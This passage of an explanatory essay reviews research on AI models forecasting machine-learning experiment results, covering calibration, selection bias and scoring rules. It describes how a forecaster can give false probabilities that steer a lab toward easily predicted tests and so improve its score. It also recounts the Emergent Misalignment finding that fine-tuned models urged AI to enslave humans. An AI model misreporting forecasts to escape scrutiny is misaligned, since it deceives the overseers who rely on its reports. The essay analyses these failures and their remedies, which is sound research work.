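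Dividing R² by the slope shows how large the result tends to be after a forecast of a given size, which is what someone who has only the forecast needs to know. For Opus 5.5, this ratio is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8, so when it forecast a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The other models' ratios are between 0.6 and 0.75. By this measure, the forecasts were somewhat too extreme. A lab should shrink large forecasts a little and also expect some of the largest effects to come from experiments with modest forecasts.

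A forecast from a written description would be less useful if the result depended on which model implemented the idea. To test this, the study had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation, and 25 pairs of scores were identical. The exceptions included vague ideas, such as one that let the implementer choose the extra data, and runs that one model cut short. A specific instruction such as "replace each compliment with a neutral sentence of the same length" would probably give more consistent results than "remove the praise".

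The models showed no clear bias toward their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, a model's forecasts for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than the other models' forecasts for those ideas, and the true difference could easily be zero.

### The noise floor

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't tell how much of the unexplained half was due to chance. Two runs with the same settings usually give slightly different results because training starts from random numbers. Even a forecaster that knew the average result of a thousand repeats would still be wrong about a single run. This remaining error is called the noise floor.

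Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this floor for TasteVal, the benchmark with separate models for designing and running experiments. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. A forecaster read the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the new score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the forecaster's error by the average change in score between consecutive experiments earlier in that attempt, so an error of 0.5 means the forecast was off by half the average change. They counted any error above 2 as 2 to limit the influence of very large errors.

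| Forecaster | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Perfect forecaster (the noise floor) | 0.211 |

The estimated error floor of 0.211 comes from running 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new random starting points. Models have an error near 0.41, which closes about half of the gap between repeating the last score and the floor. Measured from the harder baseline of repeating the best score, they have closed a little over 40 percent of the gap. The true floor is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description. If so, the models are closer to the floor than these figures suggest.

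Forecasting has improved slowly. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. On the same benchmark, the models' efficiency at designing experiments has recently doubled every three months. Evidently, either designing good experiments takes more than forecasting their scores, or small gains in forecasting improve design a lot.

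The research world model study allows a similar estimate for one environment. Wang and colleagues trained the unchanged math model 21 times, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.586 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve and is about the same for changed recipes, even a perfect forecaster would be off by about 0.47 points on average. Opus 5 was off by 1.58 points without records and 0.91 with them, so the records removed roughly 60 percent of the error above that minimum.

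### A model trained on half a million runs

Most of these tests prompted general-purpose models to make forecasts. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, specifically to predict what programs do. They trained it on 497,056 runs of programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks. About 59 percent of the training programs had crashed or run out of time. The model reads the program, a summary of the data, a list of installed software and the time limit, then predicts the text that the program would print, such as a training log with a final score, or an error message.

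Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks. Its predicted output matched the real output in 77.9 percent of cases, as judged by another language model. The match rate was 41.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that was given only a prompt. MLE-World also used at most a thirteenth of the GPU time of the larger models.

MLE-World's forecasts came within 5 percent of the true score in 78.1 percent of cases, against 18.6 percent for DeepSeek. A simple baseline that used only the task's past results, and not the program itself, reached 55.2 percent, so much of what MLE-World learned was what scores to expect on each task.

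On three tasks that were absent from its training data, MLE-World's output matched the actual output in 53.3 percent of cases, compared with 42.1 percent for DeepSeek with extra reasoning. Its lead was 11 points instead of 37. It predicted every syntax error, because these are visible in the code, and was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

### Forecasts made during a run

A lab can also start an experiment and forecast the rest from its first results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs. For each run, a model saw the settings, a description, some of the code and the first 20 percent of the curve that tracks progress, then forecast the remaining 80 percent. Forecasts received a skill score, where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means perfect.

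On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66. The best program that only extends the curve, using no other information about the experiment, had 0.62. These curves are smooth, so their early part is enough to predict most of the rest.

Reinforcement learning runs, which have noisy reward curves, were harder to forecast. The best model, Opus 5, had a skill score of 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program. Without the description and code, Opus 5's score fell to 0.33. On runs uploaded by members of the public, which often had few measurements, it scored only 0.31. No method reliably predicted early on that a run would fail.

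One part of the study comes close to testing whether models can forecast the effect of an intervention. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model 72 times, and in half of the runs they froze part of it from step 150 onward. The freezing began after the part of the training curve that the forecasting models were shown, so the early results gave no information about its effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each picked the run with the lower final error in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead when the visible curve ended would have been correct in 46 percent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also forecast that freezing would raise the error by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116.

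This result is impressive, but all 36 pairs concern the same change. They amount to one forecast that was correct under several conditions, so they don't show how often a model would be right about different changes.

### More records or more reasoning?

A lab that wants better forecasts can give the model more records or let it think for longer. Most of the evidence favors records.

| Study | Effect of past results | Effect of more reasoning or effort |
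|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning on known winners raised accuracy from 51% to 77% | Fine-tuning on the model's own written reasoning left it at 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.89 at the lowest effort | It rose from 0.61 to 0.65 without records |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three related runs cut the error on loss curves by 39% | Code tools and literature search added at most 0.11 to skill |
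| Bansal and colleagues | Not tested | R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 |

Wang and colleagues also repeated their comparison across 13 language models. The weakest model with records ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.64 against 0.62). In the study of training curves, an agent that could run code often did no better than a single answer, though it cost 2 to 5 times as much, or 4 to 18 times as much if it could also search the literature.

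Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning than the research world model study did. Opus 5.5's ordinary correlation rose by 0.11, from about 0.59 to 0.70, whereas Opus 5 gained only 0.04 in rank correlation in the research world model study. GPT-6 Astra also clearly benefited, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 didn't. The benefit was possibly larger because the forecasters in Bansal's study could see a complete small program and the exact edit, so a strong model could work out some of the consequences step by step. Deducing how a new learning-rate schedule will affect a language model after billions of words is harder. The two studies also used different models and measures.

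They don't contradict each other about records, because Bansal and colleagues deliberately supplied none. The closest they came was giving the models a description of the dataset with its first 20 rows, which helped only Opus 5.5.

The records have to be relevant. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol draw on a collection of just 17 past runs, its forecasts barely improved. The 39 percent reduction came with 1,726 runs to choose from, because the three closest were then more similar to the new run. More data even did harm in one case, when the researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on public runs. Its skill on reinforcement learning fell from -0.08 with the smallest training set to -0.64 with the largest.

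A language model isn't always necessary when good records are available. Given the same three related runs, a specialized curve-forecasting program reached a skill of 0.82, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.80. The language model's advantage is probably greatest when the records come from a different setting, as in the Nanochat case, or when the new change exists only as a description.

For the company with the flattering model, this suggests keeping a full record of every fine-tuning run, including those that changed nothing. After 30 or 40 runs, these records might improve the company's forecasts more than a newer forecasting model would. But records of the drawing-course model may not help much to predict results for a model with a different starting point.

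### From a best guess to a probability

Nearly all of these tests score a single best guess. Expected information gain requires a probability for each possible result under each explanation.

Suppose a predictor's best guess is that the new copy will flatter in 20 percent of its replies if praise was the cause and in 30 percent if forgetting was. Whether the experiment is worth running depends on how uncertain those guesses are. If results vary around each guess in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the experiment will almost certainly identify the cause, and the expected information gain is about 0.98 bits. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the gain is about 0.04 bits. A test that checks only the best guesses can't distinguish a predictor that knows whether the standard deviation is 2 or 20 points from one that doesn't.

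Wang and colleagues asked only for the median gain. The forecaster's instructions in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) specify that its main estimate is not a confidence score. Zhao and colleagues asked for a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, but their main comparison uses only the middle estimate.

Before MLE-World writes the rest of its prediction, it gives a probability to each type of error and to a run without errors. Ko and colleagues used the highest of these probabilities as a confidence score and found that predictions with higher scores were more often right. A lab can use the score to decide which forecasts to check. The probabilities may still not be calibrated, because the result doesn't show that outcomes given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time.

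There is some evidence from outside machine learning that language models can estimate how uncertain their forecasts are. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that the ranges AI models gave when forecasting the results of economic studies contained the true result about as often as they should, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. It is an open question whether the same holds for training runs.

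The outcomes in these studies are also benchmark scores, training errors, rewards or program outputs, whereas the company wants to forecast a behavior, which may be harder. The researchers mostly asked for forecasts of experiments that someone else had chosen, so high accuracy may not last once the company uses the forecasts to choose which experiments to run.

Familiarity with the tasks may also have helped the models. The Kaggle competitions are years old, and people have published many solutions to them. TasteVal's tasks are secret, so its more modest result is a better guide to how well models forecast on new problems, although its forecasters could still see earlier results from the same attempt.

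### Assistants as stand-ins for a predictor

Most of the forecasters were commercial assistants, so their forecasts may reflect their training as assistants as well as their forecasting ability. With prompting alone, GPT-4.1 seemed almost unable to predict which ideas would work, but fine-tuning on past outcomes raised its accuracy to 77 percent. Low scores for assistants may therefore underestimate what a purpose-built predictor could do.

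High scores could also overestimate how accurately the Scientist AI would forecast experiments. It would start from scratch, so it would first have to learn what today's assistants have already learned about code and training. None of these tests measures how well a model stays uncertain when several theories fit the data.

MLE-World comes closest to a purpose-built predictor, because Ko and colleagues trained it only to reproduce recorded outputs and never rewarded it for the effects of its predictions. But it began as a general language model, it doesn't weigh explicit theories, and agents chose the programs it learned from. Its results show that training on a fixed set of records can produce a useful forecaster of experiments, but not whether such a forecaster would remain free of goals at a much larger scale.

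## Do forecasts stay reliable when they decide which experiments are run?

Most forecasters tested so far had no influence on which experiments labs ran. Once a lab runs whatever its forecaster rates highest, forecasts can fail in three new ways. The top-rated experiments tend to be overrated. The lab doesn't see the results of experiments it skips, so those results can't reveal the forecaster's mistakes. And if developers score the forecaster only on completed experiments, false forecasts can improve its score by steering the lab toward ones with easily predicted results.

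### The highest forecast is usually too high

Suppose the company with the flattering model has 20 fine-tuning recipes, each of which would actually cut the share of flattering replies by 5 percentage points. The forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 forecasts will average about 8.7 points, so if the company picks that recipe, it will expect a cut of about 8.7 points and get 5. Because the recipes are equally good, the highest forecast is the one with the largest overestimate. With 25,000 equally good recipes, the highest forecast would average about 13 points.

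Rankings by expected information gain have the same weakness, and worthless tests make it worse. Because gain can't be negative, forecast errors can raise a worthless test's estimated gain but never lower it. Test C, the greeting check, has a true gain of zero because the probability of "Hello" is 0.5 under both explanations. If the forecaster mistakenly predicts 0.6 under the praise explanation and 0.4 under forgetting, the estimated gain is 0.029 bits. That is four times the gain from Test B, the intervention that suppresses praise inside the model.

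An exact posterior predictive would not overestimate the recipes it ranks highest, because it accounts for how similar recipes usually perform. If the true effects of the 20 recipes also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the right correction would move each forecast halfway toward the average. But real predictors only approximate the posterior, and a correction that worked for past experiments may not work for new kinds of proposals.

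### Training a proposer against a forecaster

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin and colleagues apply much more optimization pressure to a forecaster than choosing among 20 recipes does. In their method, LM2LM, a proposer (Qwen3.8-27B) writes changes to the training recipe of a small language model. A research world model (GPT-6 Sol) reads records of past experiments and forecasts how much each change would help. Reinforcement learning then trains the proposer to write changes that get high forecasts.

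The forecasts save money. The researchers estimate that training a proposer on real results could take 25,600 runs of about 45 GPU-hours each and cost over $16 million. LM2LM used 200 real runs.

The researchers never changed the forecaster's parameters. In one version, they also gave it the same 100 records throughout. In the full method, they paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64, each time running 31 to 38 of the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the results to the records. For a longer comparison, they continued training to step 128 and added a fourth round of runs.

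To check the forecasts, they gave each proposer 60 research situations from tasks left out of training and ran its four proposals for each. They then counted how often the forecaster put a pair of proposals in the right order. Accuracy fell from 72 percent at step 16 to 37 percent at step 128 with fixed records, but stayed between 61 and 69 percent with updated records.

The forecaster's accuracy of 37 percent was worse than guessing because training had favored proposals that it got wrong. If the proposals had only become unfamiliar, accuracy should have settled near 50 percent. By step 128, 55 percent of the proposals that the fixed-record forecaster rated above their group's average were below it, up from 18 percent at step 16.

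The two versions trained different proposers, which might explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues therefore took the proposals from the updated version and forecast them again with only the original 100 records. Accuracy at step 128 was 44 percent with the original records and 61 percent with the new ones. The proposals and the forecasting model were the same, so this gap came from the records.

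This failure occurred with a change to NanoChat, a small language model, that altered how much text the model processes between parameter updates. None of the original records covered the change. The forecaster predicted a value between +0.7 and +1.25 on the scale used for training rewards, but the real value was about −1.46. When the records stayed fixed, the change's share of NanoChat proposals rose from about 30 to 79 percent by step 64. In the full method, the first round of real runs included seven proposals with this change, and five made the model worse. The forecast then fell to −1.66, and the share was down to 8 percent by step 64.

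The researchers also compared ways of choosing the real runs. The table shows average gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte, for ordinary language models, which write text from left to right.

| Method | Real runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| LM2LM, running top-rated proposals | 200 | 17.06 |
| Same training, with 100 random records added at the start | 200 | 14.76 |
| Same training, running random current proposals | 200 | 10.84 |
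| GPT-6 Sol as proposer, shown past records | 300 | 6.15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B without training or records | 0 | −7.94 |

Running the top-rated proposals worked best, probably because this tested the changes that training was about to reinforce. The first round of randomly chosen runs included no proposals with the bad NanoChat change, so the forecaster kept rewarding it until the second round, after step 40. The proposer adjusted slowly, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals still peaked at 80 percent at step 48.

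More surprisingly, running random current proposals did worse than adding random records at the start. One misleading result partly explains this. A change to another model, OLMo, happened to improve one training task by 1.43 percent, and the forecaster began to favor it. The record was accurate but came from an unusual case. The change later appeared in 53 percent of the proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it made results worse on average.

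Updating the records limited the damage, but forecasts with 61 percent accuracy still lead to many wrong choices. Of LM2LM's proposals for ordinary language models, 39 percent made those models worse.

Reinforcement learning trained this proposer to get high forecasts, so the study shows how strong selection pressure affects a forecaster, but it doesn't test a non-agentic design. A company that picks from 20 human-written tests has no proposer that learns to exploit the forecaster's errors. The experiment generator in the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues would be more like LM2LM, since its training also favors proposals with high estimated scores.

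### Experiments that nobody runs

If a company runs only the top-rated proposals, it will catch overestimates but not underestimates, so over time the remaining errors will mostly be underestimates. Suppose the forecaster wrongly predicts that adding 50 examples of polite disagreement to the drawing course would have no effect on flattery. A company looking for a remedy won't try this, so no result will contradict the forecast. If the forecaster had instead predicted a huge effect, one run could have exposed the error.

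Completed runs also give a distorted picture of how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose the forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25 on the 20 hard tests in a menu of 100 and 0.05 on the 80 easy ones, for an overall average of 0.09. If half of the company's runs are hard tests, the average error on completed runs will be 0.15, and the forecaster will look less accurate than it is over the whole menu. A company that preferred easy tests would overestimate its accuracy.

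*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows how to remove this distortion by weighting the results. Hard tests make up 20 percent of the menu and 50 percent of the runs, so each hard run gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each easy run gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average is then 0.09 again.

These simple weights are correct if the company may draw the same test twice. If it removes each test from the menu after running it, the weights need an adjustment. With N tests on the menu, M runs in total, and a probability q of picking the test that was chosen for run number m, the weight is:

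weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

For the first of ten runs, this gives a weight of about 0.45 for a hard test and 1.55 for an easy one. If the company picks tests entirely at random, every weight is 1.

The method works fully only if every test has some chance of being picked, because no weight can recover the error on a test that the lab would never run. The lab can ensure this by picking at random from all the available tests in a small share of cases and following its usual ranking in the rest.

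Using weights to correct the bias does not always help in training. The weights improved predictions when Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines to actively chosen data, but made them slightly worse when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. Their explanation is that the weights removed only one of two biases that had partly cancelled out. Networks tend to do better on their training data than on new data, while active learning picks unusually hard examples, on which they do worse. They still recommend the weights for measuring a finished model's accuracy, where they have little downside. It is harder to tell from such a small network whether the weights would help to train a large predictor.

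There is also a Bayesian argument that no correction is needed, which MacKay made in 1992, as Farquhar and colleagues note. If the company chose Test A only because of results already in the dataset, the choice adds no information about praise or forgetting. Bayes' rule then gives the same answer as if Test A had been picked at random. But this argument assumes that the true explanation is on the list.

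Applying Bayes' rule correctly doesn't supply the results missing from neglected tests. An exact posterior would remain uncertain about those tests, though, so ranking by expected information gain would move the useful ones up. The danger is an approximate predictor that is confident without evidence, such as one that gives the polite-disagreement recipe a 99 percent chance of having no effect.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires that the dataset, as it grows, eventually contain all the information that possible observations could give about the true causal model. A lab that never runs certain kinds of tests may not meet this requirement.

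### When a false forecast gets a better score

Developers often score a probability forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − forecast)² if the event happens and forecast² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 gets the lowest expected error by stating 0.7. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and they reward honesty as long as the forecast doesn't affect what gets scored.

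That condition fails when the lab uses the forecast to choose which test to run. Suppose the lab runs the test with the most uncertain result, meaning the one whose forecast is closest to 0.5. It is choosing between Test A, the training run without praise, and a new Test D, which doubles the praise. The forecaster's honest probability that the copy will flatter is 0.5 for Test A and 0.95 for Test D.

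With honest forecasts, the company runs Test A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives 0.99 for Test A, the forecast for Test D is closer to 0.5, so the company runs Test D. The expected squared error falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Test A never runs, so nobody checks the false forecast of 0.99.

A forecaster can end up using this trick without understanding it. If developers try many versions and keep those with the lowest error on completed runs, they will tend to keep versions that make the results of hard-to-predict tests seem already known.

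Ranking tests by expected information gain doesn't prevent this. The forecaster could give a probability of 0.99 for Test A under both the praise and forgetting explanations, which would reduce the test's apparent gain to zero.

Economists and computer scientists know the problem from decision markets, in which experts forecast the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The current forecasts put the chance of making a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

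The expert is paid for improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert's expected payment is zero because there is nothing to improve in that forecast. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects a payment of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

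### Running some tests at random

Chen and colleagues analyze a remedy in which the lab gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the error on each completed run by the probability that the lab would choose that run. If Test A has a one in ten chance of running, its error counts ten times when it does run. The low chance of running and the extra weight cancel on average, so every forecast counts equally whatever its effect on the choice.

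In the example, the company could run the test that looks more uncertain 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. The table shows the forecaster's expected score, where lower is better.

| Rule | Honest forecasts | Test A falsely given 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the more uncertain test | 0.2500 | 0.0475 |
| Run it 90% of the time, without adjusting scores | 0.2298 | 0.0918 |
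| Run it 90% of the time and adjust scores | 0.2975 | 0.5376 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the false forecast still gets a better score in the second row. With adjusted scores, the false forecast makes the forecaster's score worse by 0.24.

The drawback is that the lab must sometimes run a test it considers worse. If Test A yields 0.531 bits and the alternative yields nothing, running the alternative one time in ten lowers the average to 0.478 bits. The lab can reduce this loss by making random runs rarer, since in theory any probability above zero is enough. But a test with a 1 percent chance of running has its error multiplied by 100 when it runs, so a few rare runs will dominate the forecaster's record. With 20 tests, giving the 19 less promising ones a 1 percent chance each would still use almost a fifth of all runs.

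The lab must also be willing to run any test that could be drawn, so it has to remove dangerous ones before the draw. If it relies on the same forecaster to identify them, a false forecast of harm could get a hard test removed, and the forecaster would again avoid being scored on that test.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision maker who always follows an expert's recommendation, as a lab might when choosing experiments with an AI's forecasts. They prove that a scoring rule can reward the expert for naming the best action and stating its expected value, but not for other details of the forecast, such as the probability of a particular outcome. Rewarding those details makes the expert prefer actions with predictable results. For example, if the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome, an expert scored for accuracy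 will recommend the bad one.

The rules that do work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome. A lab using such a rule would reward the forecaster according to how much the lab learned from each experiment. That would give the forecaster a stake in what happens next, which the Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The rule also wouldn't reward honest probabilities for each result under each explanation, which the lab needs to calculate expected information gain.

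Two other proposals avoid random runs. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the lab toward an easy test, because that helps its competitors too. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasts of something observable that is related to the outcome. For example, a lab could run all 20 tests on a very small model, score the forecasts of those results, and then choose freely which test to run on the large one. However, this rewards accuracy about small models, which may not flatter for the same reasons as the large one.

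### What consequence invariance changes

The false forecast for Test A is rewarded only if the score affects the forecaster that influenced the choice of test. Consequence invariance removes this connection because developers fix the training data in advance, so no answer can replace a result that is hard to predict with an easy one.

The training objective should also help. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, it reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question, including questions about tests that nobody ran. If the posterior probability for Test A is 0.5, an answer of 0.99 counts as an error even if nobody runs the test. Developers can't calculate the exact posterior, so real training would only approximate this.

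A lab could accidentally bring misreporting back. Suppose it uses two predictors for a year, then keeps the one with the lower error on the experiments the lab chose to run. That predictor may have had the lower error only because its forecasts led the lab to choose easier tests. Under the rules in the 2026 paper, the lab would have to compare the two on data fixed in advance.

Consequence invariance doesn't stop the highest forecast from being too high. This error arises after training, when the company picks the best-looking of 20 honest but imperfect forecasts. More compute should shrink the errors by bringing the predictor closer to the posterior, but it can't supply the results of tests that nobody ran.

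LM2LM's way of correcting overestimates seems compatible with consequence invariance, at least on the forecaster's side. The forecaster's parameters stayed frozen, and the measured results only entered its records. A lab could do the same with most of its runs and reserve, say, 10 out of 100 for tests chosen at random from those its ranking would leave out. A predictor trained under consequence invariance wouldn't need the random runs to reward honesty, but they could still uncover mistakes in forecasts that would otherwise go untested. If one in five of the omitted tests had a badly wrong forecast, ten random runs would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of those tests.

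## Which training experiments could a forecast replace?

Before paying for a training run, the company with the flattering model could ask how well the new model will predict text, what would happen if the company dropped 200 of the replies, whether the model's character will change, and whether anything will happen that nobody thought to ask about. Forecasts get less reliable roughly in that order.

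### The loss of a larger model

Researchers can forecast how well a large language model will predict text by training much smaller ones. They measure this ability by the loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that came next). A lower loss is better. If the training method stays the same, the loss tends to follow a curve called a scaling law:

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

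Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and a and b are numbers fitted to the small runs. For example, let c be 1.5, a be 1 and b be 0.05, and measure C in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest run has a loss of 2.5. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.39, and 10,000 times brings it to 2.13. Each tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of the remaining loss above c.

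OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of this method. The company fitted such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve from one set of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a reasoning task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

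A trend over time is less dependable than a scaling law. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to 13 of those losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Anyone who had extended the first line would have expected a drop of 0.156 to take about seven years.

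This break doesn't refute scaling laws, which relate loss to compute for one training method, while the trend over time also includes new methods and bigger budgets. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the break came because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. The shape of the curve might also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text.

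New methods can also make small runs misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. A lab that compared it with the old design at one small size would see little reason to switch. To forecast the large run, the lab would have to train both designs at several sizes and fit a separate curve to each.

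An accurate forecast of the loss also leaves most alignment questions open. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that the loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that turns the model into an assistant. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

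Loss is harder to forecast in fine-tuning, where developers often go through a small dataset several times. In the study of training curves by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 forecast 47 such runs fairly well from the early part of the curve alone, with a skill of 0.565. When it also knew how many times the run would repeat its data, its skill dropped to 0.007. It usually explained that the model being trained would memorize the data, which can happen, but it forecast a median of 2.7 times the improvement that followed. For one run that ended at a loss of 0.526, it forecast 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full description.

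### The effect of removing data

Another common question is how a model would have turned out with slightly different training data. The drawing course might have 3,000 replies in 50 lessons, and the company might want to know which lessons contribute most to the flattery. The direct method is to train 50 new copies, leaving a different lesson out of each.

A datamodel is a formula that predicts a trained model's behavior from the list of examples in its training data. In the simplest version, each example has a weight and the weights add up:

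forecast share of flattering replies = starting value + sum of the weights of all replies included

To find the weights, researchers train many models on random parts of the data and fit the formula to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced the method in *Datamodels* (2022), training hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers. With the weights, researchers can forecast the effect of leaving out any lesson by computing one sum. But if fitting the formula takes thousands of runs, a company saves nothing by using it to avoid 50.

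Influence methods try to get the weights from a single trained model. They first ask how the model's parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less, then how that shift would change the behavior of interest. For a dataset of n examples, the classic formula is:

change from removing an example ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of the behavior) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

A gradient lists how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the remaining data constrain the parameters more, so removing one example moves them less. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it for large models. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best solution, which is rarely true of neural networks. As a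 result, forecasts for large networks have often correlated only weakly with the results of real retraining.

Ilyas and Engstrom drop that assumption in *MAGIC* (2025). Their method works backward through an actual training run to calculate how the final behavior would have changed if each example had counted slightly more or less. It keeps the random starting point and the order of the data fixed, which removes the random differences between runs. When they removed small random parts of the data and retrained, the forecasts matched the real changes closely, and much better than those of earlier methods.

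With a method like this, the company could estimate the effect of all 50 lessons from one run and one backward calculation. It would need another backward calculation for each further behavior, such as rudeness. The company would still need the first run, so the method can only replace variations on an experiment that someone has already done.

Test A, the training run without the praise, is a large change because it edits almost every reply. Nearly all of the drawing-course replies contain praise, so if a model starts to flatter once a third of its training replies do, removing a few compliments would change nothing. A method that extrapolates from small changes would then wrongly forecast that removing all of the praise changes nothing either.

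### Changes in character

For larger changes to the data, researchers can look for signs of a particular trait before training. Some forecasting tools don't attempt this. For example, *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a tool that forecasts fine-tuning performance from data statistics and short trial runs, and warns that the tool is not a safety filter.

Persona vectors are one way to screen data for traits. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that is associated with a trait such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can find one from just a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait, then under instructions to avoid it. The program averages the activations for each group of answers and subtracts one average from the other.

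Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses these directions to screen a dataset. A program measures how far the activations for each training reply point in the trait's direction, then does the same for the model's own reply to the same prompt. The average difference shows how strongly the data would pull the model away from its current behavior. If the drawing-course replies average 3.0 along the sycophancy vector and the chat model's own replies average 1.2, the difference of 1.8 is a warning. If the edited replies average 1.3, the difference is only 0.1.

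The study fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that either openly showed a trait or contained errors in subjects such as medicine and math. The more a model's activations moved along a persona vector during training, the more strongly it showed the trait (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). These correlations use movement measured after training, so they don't measure the screen's accuracy. The difference calculated from the data before training also predicted the trait well. In real chat data, it found replies that increased a trait even after another language model had removed the obvious examples.

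Vectors for a different trait also predicted the outcome, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. A high sycophancy score may therefore partly indicate that the data encourage bad behavior in general.

The screen would forecast that Test A produces no flattery, because the edited replies barely point toward sycophancy. But that forecast is based on the assumption that the praise causes the flattery. If the model flatters because narrow training made it forget how to disagree, the cause isn't in the wording of the replies, and the screen wouldn't detect it. The company can't use the forecast to choose between the two explanations, though it could check how often the screen had been right about other narrow datasets without praise.

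### Results that surprised researchers

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) reports the most famous example of an unexpected change in character. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for code with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. About 20 percent of its answers to a few selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

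The control experiments would have been hard to forecast too. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code caused almost no misalignment. The effect seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the assistant's intentions.

Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than answers collected afterward, when many people would say they had expected the results, but the survey didn't collect probabilities.

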